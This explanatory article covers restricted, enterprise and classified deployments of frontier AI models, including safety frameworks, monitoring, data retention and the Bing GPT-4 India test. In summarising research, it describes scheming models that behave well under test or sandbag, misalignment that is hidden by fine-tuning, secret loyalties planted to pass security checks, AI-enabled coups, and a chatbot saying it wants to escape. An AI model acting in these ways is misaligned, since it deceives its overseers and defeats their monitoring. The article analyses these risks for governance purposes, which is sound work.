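# Early-access, enterprise and classified government deployments of frontier AI models

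## Restricted access to frontier models and the steps of a safety process

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build these models. Most people use them through public chat services or software that calls them over the internet. Since 2022, developers have also supplied frontier models to selected testers, large companies and national security agencies before public release, or in versions they never released publicly.

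In a restricted deployment, chosen outside parties use a model while the general public has no access to that model or version. It is usually called early access if the developer plans a wider release or may yet decide on one. Restricted deployment differs from internal use, in which the developer's own employees work with the model on systems the developer controls. It also differs from public release, after which anyone who accepts the terms can try the model, and academics, journalists and rival firms can publish its faults. If the public gets a version of a model with strict safeguards (everything that limits harmful use, from the model's training to checks on accounts) and a few approved customers get a version with looser ones, only the looser version is a restricted deployment.

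Trusted testers are researchers, security specialists or government test bodies who look for faults over a limited period, and the developer generally wants to see everything they do. Enterprise partners are companies that use the model in their own business or build it into a product, so a single contract can bring the model to many people. These companies have trade secrets to protect, and some contracts include zero data retention, meaning the developer does not store the customer's requests or the model's answers. National security agencies (armed forces, intelligence services and the ministries that oversee them) may want the model for work that the developer forbids to ordinary customers, and they often cannot let the developer see their requests.

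Some of that work happens on classified networks, which are government computer networks that hold secret or top-secret information and have no link to the public internet. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) grades cloud systems by Impact Level. Level 6 covers information classified up to secret. Officials and suppliers use the term Level 7 more loosely for more sensitive systems, generally those that hold top-secret material. A developer's engineers can look inside classified systems only if they are cleared staff, meaning the government has approved them to see classified information, and the agency gives permission. New software must pass the agency's checks before it is installed, so a correction that public users get at once may reach these systems later.

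### Seven steps and what each one needs

A developer's safety process centres on a safety framework, its published rules on which tests and protections a model needs at each level of capability. Contracts, the policing of accounts and much of the training fall partly outside the framework. Seven steps cover most of the process, and dividing it this way is fairly conventional. For example, a framework text on the website of METR (2025), an organisation that tests frontier models, has headings for evaluations, mitigations, monitoring after release, external evaluators, model reports and readiness for serious incidents.

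1. Capability and alignment tests before deployment. Testers measure how much the model could help with, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and whether it deceives people or works against its instructions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), capability testers use a version that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best supporting software available. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what users may later get out of the model. The step needs time before handover, and it needs the tested version to match the delivered one, tools and permissions included. A test of the public model is weaker evidence about a variant that the developer has retrained for one customer.

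2. Trained refusals. The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. This training sits in the model's parameters, so it goes wherever the model goes, including onto a machine with no outside connection. It works only as long as nobody trains it away: in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company warns that the release or unauthorised modification of a model's parameters may let people strip out its safeguards. Users also find jailbreaks, prompts that get past a refusal, and a weakness in the training itself lasts until the developer supplies a new version.

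3. Classifiers. A classifier is a separate model that screens requests or answers and can flag or block them. In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding plan, still on the page where Anthropic (2026) keeps the history of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for classifiers that score an answer while the main model is still writing it. The developer would retrain them regularly on newly found jailbreaks. Classifiers need computing power next to the model, text they can read, and a supply of updates. They also need attackers to practise on. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses, against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. It compared the results with those of an automated attack system, and in October it declared its goal met: an internal method at least as good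 as all the bounty hunters together. That helps a restricted customer's safety only if the same classifiers stand in front of the customer's copy.

4. Monitoring of use. A single request can look harmless when a month of requests from the same account does not. In the plan of 2024, Anthropic described a small, cheap model that scans conversations and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. OpenAI lists human investigators, reviews of aggregate patterns and bans. All of this needs logs, the right to read them and people to do the reading. Zero data retention takes away the store of logs, while a classified network can keep the logs and shut out the developer. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of November, the company wrote that it now monitors frontier models in "most internal and external deployment settings", and in every internal one where the model uses tools.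 "Most" leaves room for outside customers whom OpenAI does not watch.

5. The usage policy. These are the developer's rules on what customers may do with its models. Anthropic's revised policy, in force from 12 November 2026, restricts weapons development, unauthorised surveillance and deceptive campaigns, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026). The policy needs a contract that includes it, some way of noticing a breach, and a penalty the developer can actually impose. It carries more weight than its place in the list suggests, because safety frameworks deal only with very large harms. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Unlawful surveillance of one person falls far below that, and the usage policy is where a developer would have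 to forbid it.

6. Response to incidents. When a safeguard fails, the developer repairs it, suspends the account or withdraws the model. Anthropic planned to retrain classifiers quickly against each new jailbreak and, where no patch was ready, to change the model's standing instructions in the meantime. Somebody has to tell the developer that something went wrong, and the developer has to hold the power to update the model or switch it off. If the customer runs the model on its own sealed network, the customer may hold that power instead.

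7. Published reports with outside testing. The usual report is the system card, in which a developer describes a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments" but may redact them to protect intellectual property or safety. It brings in outside evaluators if it judges that a deployment warrants them and they are available. Outsiders can test only what they can reach, so they need the version and the safeguards that customers really use, and permission to publish. A report also needs an occasion. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company undertook to publish its findings "with each frontier model release", and a variant that stays with one customer may never have a release in that sense.

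A developer can finish the tests and refusal training before it hands over the model. It can supply classifiers with the model, but they become outdated. Monitoring, usage policy enforcement and incident response continue for as long as the customer uses the model, so either the developer must stay connected to it or the customer must do this work.

### What the frameworks count as deployment

Google DeepMind defines external deployment most plainly, as the release of a model to entities outside Google, including small private releases to particular organisations as well as general releases. Before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, the company assesses how close the model is to its critical capability levels, the points at which a model without added protection could contribute to severe harm. Once a model reaches one of these levels, external deployment should go ahead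 only after an internal governance body has judged the remaining risk acceptable. To make that judgment, the body must have a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk has been reduced enough.

This definition applies regardless of the number of customers, but a footnote makes an exception for "low-risk external deployments", such as those to a small number of trusted testers. Google DeepMind may skip the capability assessment for these if the governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable even assuming that the model has reached a critical level. This is sensible for a dozen testers, because the governance body can assume the worst about the model and ask whether those people could do serious harm with it. However, the glossary's definition of "low-risk" covers small-scale private releases "restricted to particular external groups or organizations" without considering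 the nature of their work. A contract with one intelligence agency could meet that definition, although the governance body would still have to accept the risk.

A later version of a model gets a new capability assessment only if it has meaningful new abilities that could change the earlier judgment. A variant with the same abilities but fewer refusals would probably not get one. But if the model had already reached a critical level, the review of remaining risk would still apply to its deployment outside Google.

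Private releases came under this review gradually. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a revised framework that required an approved safety case before "general availability", a phrase that on its face excludes a release to a few partners. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) announced the next version, which applied the review to external launches in general and to large-scale internal use of models with advanced abilities in AI research.

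OpenAI lists "covered deployments" instead of defining them. Its framework applies to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI has not dealt with in an earlier safeguards report. Examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, and systems that act on their own inside the company if they substantially advance the frontier. The list also includes existing models whose conditions of use change significantly, for example because customers may now retrain them or because OpenAI hands over their weights (the trained parameters). OpenAI makes no exemption for small releases. Supplying an existing model to a government under new terms can therefore be enough to reopen the safety review.

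Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity, needs safeguards against misuse before external deployment. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development. The requirements for internal use are lighter. A critic pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that cybersecurity is the only category in which a High rating requires safeguards against a misaligned model, one that causes harm of its own accord, and that this requirement applies to large-scale internal deployment.

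OpenAI's scheme treats customer selection as a safeguard. The company accepts three kinds of argument that a model is safe from malicious users: that they cannot get dangerous help from it, that monitors will catch them in time, or that the people with access will not use it for severe harm. OpenAI calls the last "trust-based access" and supports it with identity checks, established customer relationships and special usage policies. One kind of argument can be enough if it adequately addresses the risk. As written, the scheme could therefore allow OpenAI to give a sufficiently trusted customer a model with few refusals and little monitoring.

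OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, and it must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The text is version 2, from April 2025, and it does not fully cover what has happened since. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated a model as Critical for cybersecurity for the first time. Version 2 had set no standard of protection for that level, and only required OpenAI to halt further development until it had written one. By November OpenAI was describing research, internal deployment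 and external deployment as separate stages, with a safety review before each advance. It described external deployment as the stage at which models reach people and organisations "more broadly", which does not quite fit a model that goes only to a handful of agencies.

Anthropic builds its policy around periodic reports more than around launches. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it called voluntary. This complete rewrite introduced Risk Reports, in which the company estimates the combined risk from all its deployed models. Anthropic has since revised the policy three times, and version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026. The reports can also cover models that are not public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, has sections on the coverage of unreleased models and on the review before internal deployment. The company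 mentions neither a minimum number of customers nor a separate track for governments in its public notes on the policy's versions.

The notes do include an exception for selected partners, but only in the non-binding plan of 2024. Anthropic proposed to adjust its standard safeguards for partners after vetting their trustworthiness and the benefit of their intended use. The vetting would be a "compensating control" for the safeguards Anthropic had loosened. This is similar to OpenAI's trust-based access, with the useful addition that Anthropic would examine the purpose as well as the customer.

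It is unclear how firmly these steps bind the companies. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership can decide without it, and the board may reverse leadership's decision. Google DeepMind leaves such decisions to governance bodies that it does not name, and a reviewer in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section thin and outside accountability limited. Anthropic has gone somewhat further. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have a say in who sits on the board, can request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewer.

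*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a list by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's lobbying. Calvin charges that version 3 abandons earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including a delay to its Mythos model. Both lists can be accurate, because a company may act with restraint even after removing its commitment to do so.

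Google DeepMind and OpenAI have no special rule for governments. Both treat an army or an intelligence service as an outside customer, subject to the same tests, reviews and exceptions as any other. Those exceptions suit a government agency unusually well, because it is a small, private customer whose identity is known. For trust-based access, OpenAI lists one way to check that the trust was justified, which is to widen access gradually and monitor carefully for abuse. The developer may be unable to do that monitoring on a classified network, and neither company's framework assigns it to anyone else.

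## How limited access could lower or raise the risk of catastrophe

When OpenAI began offering its language model GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model on its own servers and let only approved users send requests. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) named this practice and argued for it as a safety measure. Anyone who holds a model's parameters can copy them, retrain them and pass them on, and the developer cannot take them back. Someone who can only send requests can use the model without having its parameters. Shevlane compares this kind of access to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building.

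The developer can then set rules on who may use the model, for what, and how often. It also needs controls on modification and copying, because otherwise users could remove the rules. Shevlane doubts that a developer can get the same effect by publishing a model with a piece missing. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive, by releasing it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it.

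Structured access and restricted deployment overlap only partly. A public chat service with accounts, monitoring and bans is a form of structured access, although anyone can join. A model that runs on a customer's own sealed machines may have very few users, but the developer has lost much of the control that Shevlane valued, and he calls structured access for local copies "an uphill struggle".

### Fewer users and more time

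Limited access could lower the risk of catastrophe by keeping out people who want to do harm. One malicious user among hundreds of millions might be enough to cause a biological attack, so cutting the number of users to a few thousand known people should greatly reduce that danger. Malicious users could still get in, because developers usually vet organisations rather than individual employees, and thieves can steal logins. Vetting also does little about a misaligned model, which may cause harm even when its users mean well.

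Limited access can also give defenders time to prepare. A model that finds security flaws in software is useful to both attackers and the software's maintainers. If the maintainers get it a few months earlier, they can fix flaws before attackers have the same help. People without access to the model also benefit if they install the updates. But the head start ends when a rival developer releases a comparable model, and a few months may be enough to fix a browser but not to develop and distribute a vaccine.

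Finally, the developer may find problems while it can still withdraw the model. Government testers reported unsafe behaviour in unreleased models in 2026. Shevlane points out that a developer who hosts a model can remove a capability that turns out to be unsafe. This is easier before millions of people and thousands of products depend on the model. But a small group tries fewer things. If 100 testers each run 100 tasks, they have only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks. Early access also leads to a decision about whether to release the model more widely, which a deployment meant to stay closed may never require.

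### How a closed deployment could make things worse

The opposing argument is mostly about misaligned models, and it has several steps. A model has harmful tendencies that its tests fail to reveal. Its customers trust it and do sensitive work, so they connect it to important systems and let it act there. Few people watch what it does. When something goes wrong, the people who notice cannot tell the developer, or they assume the failure is isolated. The developer then leaves the problem unfixed and may carry it into the next model. Preventing any of these steps would make the outcome less likely.

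Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) make much of this argument in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, written for Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. Their claims about limited testing, weak safeguards and broad permissions are about internal deployment, where a company uses its own model. They acknowledge that these claims are partly speculative because companies disclose little about internal use.

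An army or a bank is an outside customer, so the argument applies to it only by analogy. However, in a footnote, Stix and colleagues list government partners and early-access testers among the select groups that may get privileged access to a model. They think giving access only to such groups could reduce risk but could also reduce oversight of what the groups use the model for.

Stix and colleagues discuss scheming, in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming model might pass its tests by behaving well whenever it appears to be under test, or by deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Researchers have observed crude forms of this in controlled settings. A model that can fool its testers before a closed deployment can also fool them before a public release, so closed deployment makes this failure more likely only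 if the developer tests less or the customer receives a different model from the one tested.

### Why tests may not hold for a retrained variant

Developers often adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. This changes parameters that the model uses for many kinds of task, so examples about one subject can alter its answers on others. Tests run before fine-tuning therefore may not show how a retrained government variant behaves. A government customer might want such a variant so that the model refuses less often when handling classified material, as Anthropic's Claude Gov models do.

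In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported an effect of this kind and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for Python code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without warning the user. They then asked the retrained model questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. A second model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence.

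On eight questions that the researchers had selected for showing interesting behaviour, 20% of the answers were misaligned. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the figure was 6% (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*). The lower figure is more reliable because nobody had picked those questions for their results. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect. It also largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same insecure code as material for a security course (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). This suggests that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the examples as well as their content.

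Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They also produced it by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for certain answers instead of having it copy examples.

One of their results is reassuring about variants with fewer refusals, because a lack of refusal training was not enough to cause broad misalignment. A version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests scored 7% on their measure of misalignment because of bad answers in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. But in another experiment, when the researchers rewarded reasoning models for wrong answers, the versions without refusal training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary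 ones.

Wang and colleagues also found that, after training on insecure code, further training on about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show that training on harmless examples can hide misalignment instead of removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompt more like the insecure training examples, the figure rose to 22.3%. In a separate experiment, they trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless examples, and some misalignment still appeared when the prompt contained hints of code.

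A government customer's prompts may closely resemble the data used to retrain its variant of the model and differ considerably from a public test. A developer could run its usual tests and get a clean result without testing the situations in which the customer will use the model.

Later work disagrees about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open-weight models showed it in both training runs, and three more showed it in one. The two that showed it in both runs each had more than 200 billion parameters, so the good results from small models are weak evidence that frontier models would avoid the effect. It usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven affected runs, the researchers could avoid it by stopping early and still keep at least 90% of what the model had learned.

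Some of the findings are also fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes the effect as "considerably more brittle than prior work may imply". In those experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign a model almost at once, but this was largely an artefact of answer length. Nadaf, who tested one 14-billion-parameter model, did not reproduce the contrast between insecure code and the same code framed as teaching material. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of the graded answers were misaligned after the insecure version, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after the educational one.

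It is also unclear which training data are safe. *Position* (2026), a paper on the need for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports misaligned answer rates of 5.88% after training on harmless but unusual aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after training on scatological ones. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models and 13 sets of training data. For 12 of the sets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls showed almost no misalignment. The study also found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave very differently, for example in how much they deceived or flattered users. A single score could therefore miss the behaviour that matters most to a particular customer.

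The form of the data may also matter. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), training on human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on artificial questions and answers made from the same content did. If this holds more widely, an agency's archive of old reports might be safer training material than examples written by another model.

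None of these experiments used a variant made for a government. As an illustration, Schreiber and Goldstein describe a defence ministry that accidentally makes a model deceptive by retraining it to refuse less, but they did not test this. The results don't show that any particular government variant is misaligned, but they do give developers a good reason to test each variant again, with prompts similar to those its customer will write.

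### Sensitive work and few observers

Once a model has passed its tests, the danger depends on what it can access and do. Stix and colleagues distinguish between permission to read information, to create new tools or code, and to carry out actions. An AI company might give its own model all three, including access to the code that trains its successor. An intelligence agency is unlikely to grant that access, but it may give a model secret files and a part in decisions about military operations. But agencies have long experience restricting what each user can see, and a model on a classified network cannot simply send a copy of itself over the public internet. Wide permissions also exist outside closed deployments, where ordinary companies give models passwords and control of important systems.

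The number of observers matters less than how closely they look. Ten specialists who check every action may catch more faults than a million users who skim the answers. But a public model also has observers who work for neither the developer nor the customer and have no reason to keep quiet. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that public scrutiny often leads companies to fix problems, but that companies get no such signals from the public when they use their own models internally. A closed deployment to an outside customer falls between the two, because the customer can complain. If the system is classified, however, the complaint may be secret, and the engineers who could correct the model may not be allowed to read it. Staff with security clearances could reduce this problem, as could an agreed way to describe faults without revealing the mission.

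Fewer uses and weaker detection can offset each other. Suppose, for example, a model fails once in every 100,000 tasks in both public and closed use.

| | Public service | Closed service |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10 million | 1 million |
| Failures | 100 | 10 |
| Share of failures caught | 90% | 10% |
| Failures caught | 90 | 1 |
| Failures unseen | 10 | 9 |

The closed service has a tenth as many failures as the public one but almost as many unseen failures, and an unseen failure is nine times as likely per task. With these numbers, though, the closed service could not have more unseen failures than the public one even if it caught none, because it has only ten failures in total. Concluding that it is more dangerous would require further evidence or assumptions.

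The most important factor to add is the harm each failure does. If an unseen failure in the closed service does ten times as much damage, because the model works on weapons or secret networks, the nine failures there do as much damage as 90 in the public service. Unseen failures in the closed service could also do less damage, if it mainly summarises documents that an analyst checks afterwards. Caught failures can do harm too, because someone may notice them only after the damage is done, and the public service has 90 of them.

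The failure rates may also differ. A retrained variant could fail more often, as could a model given harder or less familiar tasks. If the model is scheming, its failures may be concentrated where nobody is checking, so a single detection rate would not apply to all of them. The example also leaves out deliberate misuse, the risk that limited access is best at reducing.

Finally, the table covers only one period, and developers learn from failures. Suppose the 90 failures caught in the public service let the developer halve the failure rate. If the next period has the same number of tasks, the public service will have five unseen failures. The closed service will have nine if it does not receive the correction, and four or five if it does. A closed deployment can therefore benefit from a public one if the two models are similar enough for the same correction to work and the customer installs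 it promptly.

### Concentrated power

A model that works exactly as its users intend could still contribute to a catastrophe if those users want to seize power. A coup normally needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a leader would need far fewer of these people if advanced AI systems did their work.

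They describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Developers could build in a secret loyalty that passes security tests and takes effect only after a customer has installed the system. Or a few people in a company or government could have sole access to AI with exceptional abilities in areas such as strategy, weapons design or cyberattacks. A company's leaders could exploit sole access through internal use alone, but systems that replace soldiers must be in military use, and a secret loyalty could reach an army through an ordinary contract.

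Stix and colleagues concentrate on a company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research and pulls far ahead of everyone else without outsiders noticing. In their example of a coup, a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to a new model. Both scenarios involve internal use, so they are little help in judging the risk when a ministry rents a model. Stix and colleagues also consider a risk that does apply to outside deployments: governments could come to depend on advanced AI for critical operations, which would give power to the companies that control it.

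Shevlane anticipates the complaint that structured access puts too much power in developers' hands, and replies that governments can regulate who gets access or independent bodies can decide. He also doubts that giving everyone a technology makes power more equal. Handcuffs, for example, are widely available but mostly help the police, who have the legal right to use them. He adds that a developer that controls access can refuse a government that wants to use AI for political repression. This works only if the developer is willing and able to refuse, and a powerful government may be the hardest customer to turn down.

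The fear of a coup and the fear of a misaligned model are in some tension, because people planning a coup need a model that obeys them. But the two dangers could occur together. A group that replaces soldiers and officials with AI removes people who might have stopped either the group or the AI.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to share advanced systems with several independent parties, enforce rules against misuse and check models for secret loyalties. They do not recommend releasing everything to the public. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. This would make it harder for one company or official to control everything, although each supplier's model would need its own tests and monitoring.

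## Enterprise partners: GPT-4 in Bing and today's business contracts

As an enterprise partner of OpenAI, Microsoft gave some people early access to the language model GPT-4 through the preview of its new Bing search engine. Minutes after OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that the preview had run on it for five weeks, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Has Been Using OpenAI's New GPT-4 For Five-Weeks* (2023). Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and had opened the preview only to a limited set of users, as Fortune (2023) reported that February. Microsoft had also run an earlier and much quieter trial in India, apparently without the approval it was supposed to get.

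The two companies had a Deployment Safety Board to approve such launches. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that the companies had set up the board's processes in 2021, before any law required them. They agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment", which included finding out what the model could do. Microsoft named GPT-4 among the models they had reviewed. Its statement can be true even if the review came after the first users in India had access to the model.

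### The test in India

Futurism reported that testers in India were complaining about the chatbot on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum by late November 2022, more than two months before the new Bing launched in the West. American users met similar problems in February. In a long exchange with a New York Times columnist, the chatbot wrote that its name was really Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with him. Microsoft said at the time, in a statement printed by Semafor, that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". The statement did not specify which model testers were using in late 2022.

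*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises part of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the company's directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the safety board had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval.

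Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet that relayed a New Yorker investigation, adds that Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice. Another director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally after a board meeting where Altman had not mentioned it. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

The public first heard of the missing approval in 2024 from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI and helped to organise a public warning by current and former employees. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that he said only that some of the staff thought Microsoft had put a new GPT-4 version into Bing before anyone had tested it properly. This was his only specific complaint in the New York Times article, according to Platformer, which also reported that Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw had told the Times that the India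 tests did not involve GPT-4. Microsoft later reversed its position and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. Madhyamam places the reversal after the New Yorker investigation, but that date rests on a second-hand report and may be wrong.

Microsoft has admitted which model it used, but the claim that nobody had cleared the test comes from people on OpenAI's side. Toner's discovery about the three enhancements is a separate matter, although people often tell the two stories together. The accounts also conflict over what OpenAI knew. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI advised against it. Perhaps some staff knew beforehand, Altman knew at some point, and the directors found out last.

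Yusuf Mehdi, the Microsoft vice president in charge of consumer marketing, defended early testing in February 2023, saying of such products, "You have to get it out and test it with people." NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* criticises this approach and favours keeping new products in the laboratory until they are safe. The India trial partly supports both positions. Ordinary users found faults that experts might have missed and reported them in public. But the chatbot still had faults of the same kind when it reached American users, so the reports either did not reach the right engineers or did not change enough.

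The safety board depended on both companies choosing to consult it, which was a weakness because Microsoft could launch the test without clearance, and did. The board may still exist. A chart that OpenAI (2025) published that October lists a "DSB" beside the company's internal Safety Advisory Group.

### Buying a model directly or through a cloud company

Most enterprise customers today have much less control over a model than Microsoft had over GPT-4. They send requests to servers owned by the developer or by a cloud company that resells the model. The choice of seller affects who keeps the records.

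Anthropic sells its Claude models directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For its most capable models, it requires the seller to keep each request and answer for at least 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic handles these logs if a customer buys from it directly or uses the version of its platform that Amazon's cloud offers. The logs stay in Amazon's cloud if the customer uses Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several developers, and in Google's cloud if the customer uses Google's Agent Platform. In Microsoft Foundry, customers set retention separately for each Azure subscription, and a customer with zero data retention must open another subscription to use these models.

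Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that the company's policies for these models apply on every platform, and that automated systems screen the stored text for harmful content. It says a small set of Anthropic's approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, and that the company records every such access in a log the reviewers cannot alter. It does not say whether these reviewers can also open conversations stored at Amazon or Google, or whether the cloud company's staff must do so.

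Suspending a customer may also take an extra step. Anthropic can act directly against an account on its own platform. But someone who uses its programming tool, Claude Code, through Bedrock or Google logs in with the cloud company's credentials, so cutting them off completely probably requires that company's help. Some customers build Claude into products they sell to others, which puts another company between Anthropic and the user. Palantir plays a similar role for some government agencies. Each added company must also notice problems and pass them on.

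Microsoft likewise resells OpenAI's models on Azure under its own contracts. Azure customers have to consult Microsoft's terms on logging and abuse, because OpenAI's published terms cover OpenAI's own service.

### What the retention terms allow

On its own service, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. These can contain prompts, answers and classifier results. OpenAI may keep them longer if the law requires it or if reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. It does not train its models on this data unless the customer agrees.

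Customers can apply for one of two settings that keep the text of their requests and answers out of these logs. Modified Abuse Monitoring leaves all product features available, including ones that store data to work. Zero data retention also prevents OpenAI's main interfaces from storing answers. A customer that uploads files or fine-tunes a model still leaves data with OpenAI, because zero data retention doesn't cover those features. Under both settings, the customer becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies.

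Under OpenAI's terms, a business that wants its data stored in a region outside the United States must first get approval for special abuse-monitoring controls. In Canada, Japan, India and Britain, among other places, these controls are either Modified Abuse Monitoring or zero data retention. A company that only wanted its data kept in Japan therefore also gets less monitoring, which is probably a larger effect than OpenAI intended.

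OpenAI makes some exceptions. It scans images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected cases for manual review whatever the customer's settings. It also reserves the right to declare particular models ineligible for zero data retention for particular customers, if it tells them in writing beforehand. There are two versions of this:

- Under "Private Retention", OpenAI keeps encrypted logs on infrastructure that it manages. Automated systems can check them, but staff may not read them unless the law requires it.
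- Under "Safety Retention", which OpenAI can impose when this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, staff may read any content that its classifiers flag.

Anthropic applied its rule to specific models rather than specific customers. From 9 June 2026, businesses could not use Claude Fable 5 with zero data retention. The same rule applied to Claude Mythos 5, which is available only to approved partners. The terms for older models did not change. Anthropic calls the restricted models "Covered Models" and has added each new Fable and Mythos version to the list, most recently on 9 November.

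Anthropic's data retention requirement lasted less than three months in its strict form. On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised to keep offering zero retention and previewed Private Safety Processing, a replacement for stored logs. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented this as a contrast with Anthropic. About two weeks later, Anthropic announced its own replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and offered eligible customers temporary zero retention on the Fable models until the system was ready. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to pushback from enterprises. Competition may also have affected the timing, but Anthropic says it developed the system with more than 100 customers, which it is unlikely to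 have done in two weeks.

The word "drops" slightly overstates the change. The Stack points out that under the new arrangement customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. They store it in their own cloud accounts, with their own encryption keys if they wish, and automated systems search it for signs of serious misuse.

OpenAI's replacement works similarly, but OpenAI and Anthropic have described different rules for what happens after an alert. OpenAI receives the category and severity of the suspected misuse and can use these to decide on enforcement. The customer gets the full alert and can share the underlying text with OpenAI to appeal. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that flags go directly to the customer, whose own staff "take it from there". It does not mention Anthropic also receiving a signal.

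### Following an attack through the accounts

Suppose a thief steals the login of an engineer at a payments company and uses it to ask a frontier model for code that gets past a hospital's login page. The thief claims the job is an authorised security test.

In a standard account, the model may refuse, or a classifier may block the answer if it does not. Suppose the request gets past both, because security specialists also ask for such code. The developer stores the exchange. A few days later, the thief opens a new conversation and asks for a program that searches a database for patient records, then one that copies large files without attracting attention. Automated systems can compare the three requests and flag that together they look like a theft. A reviewer can then read them, and the developer can suspend the login and warn the payments company.

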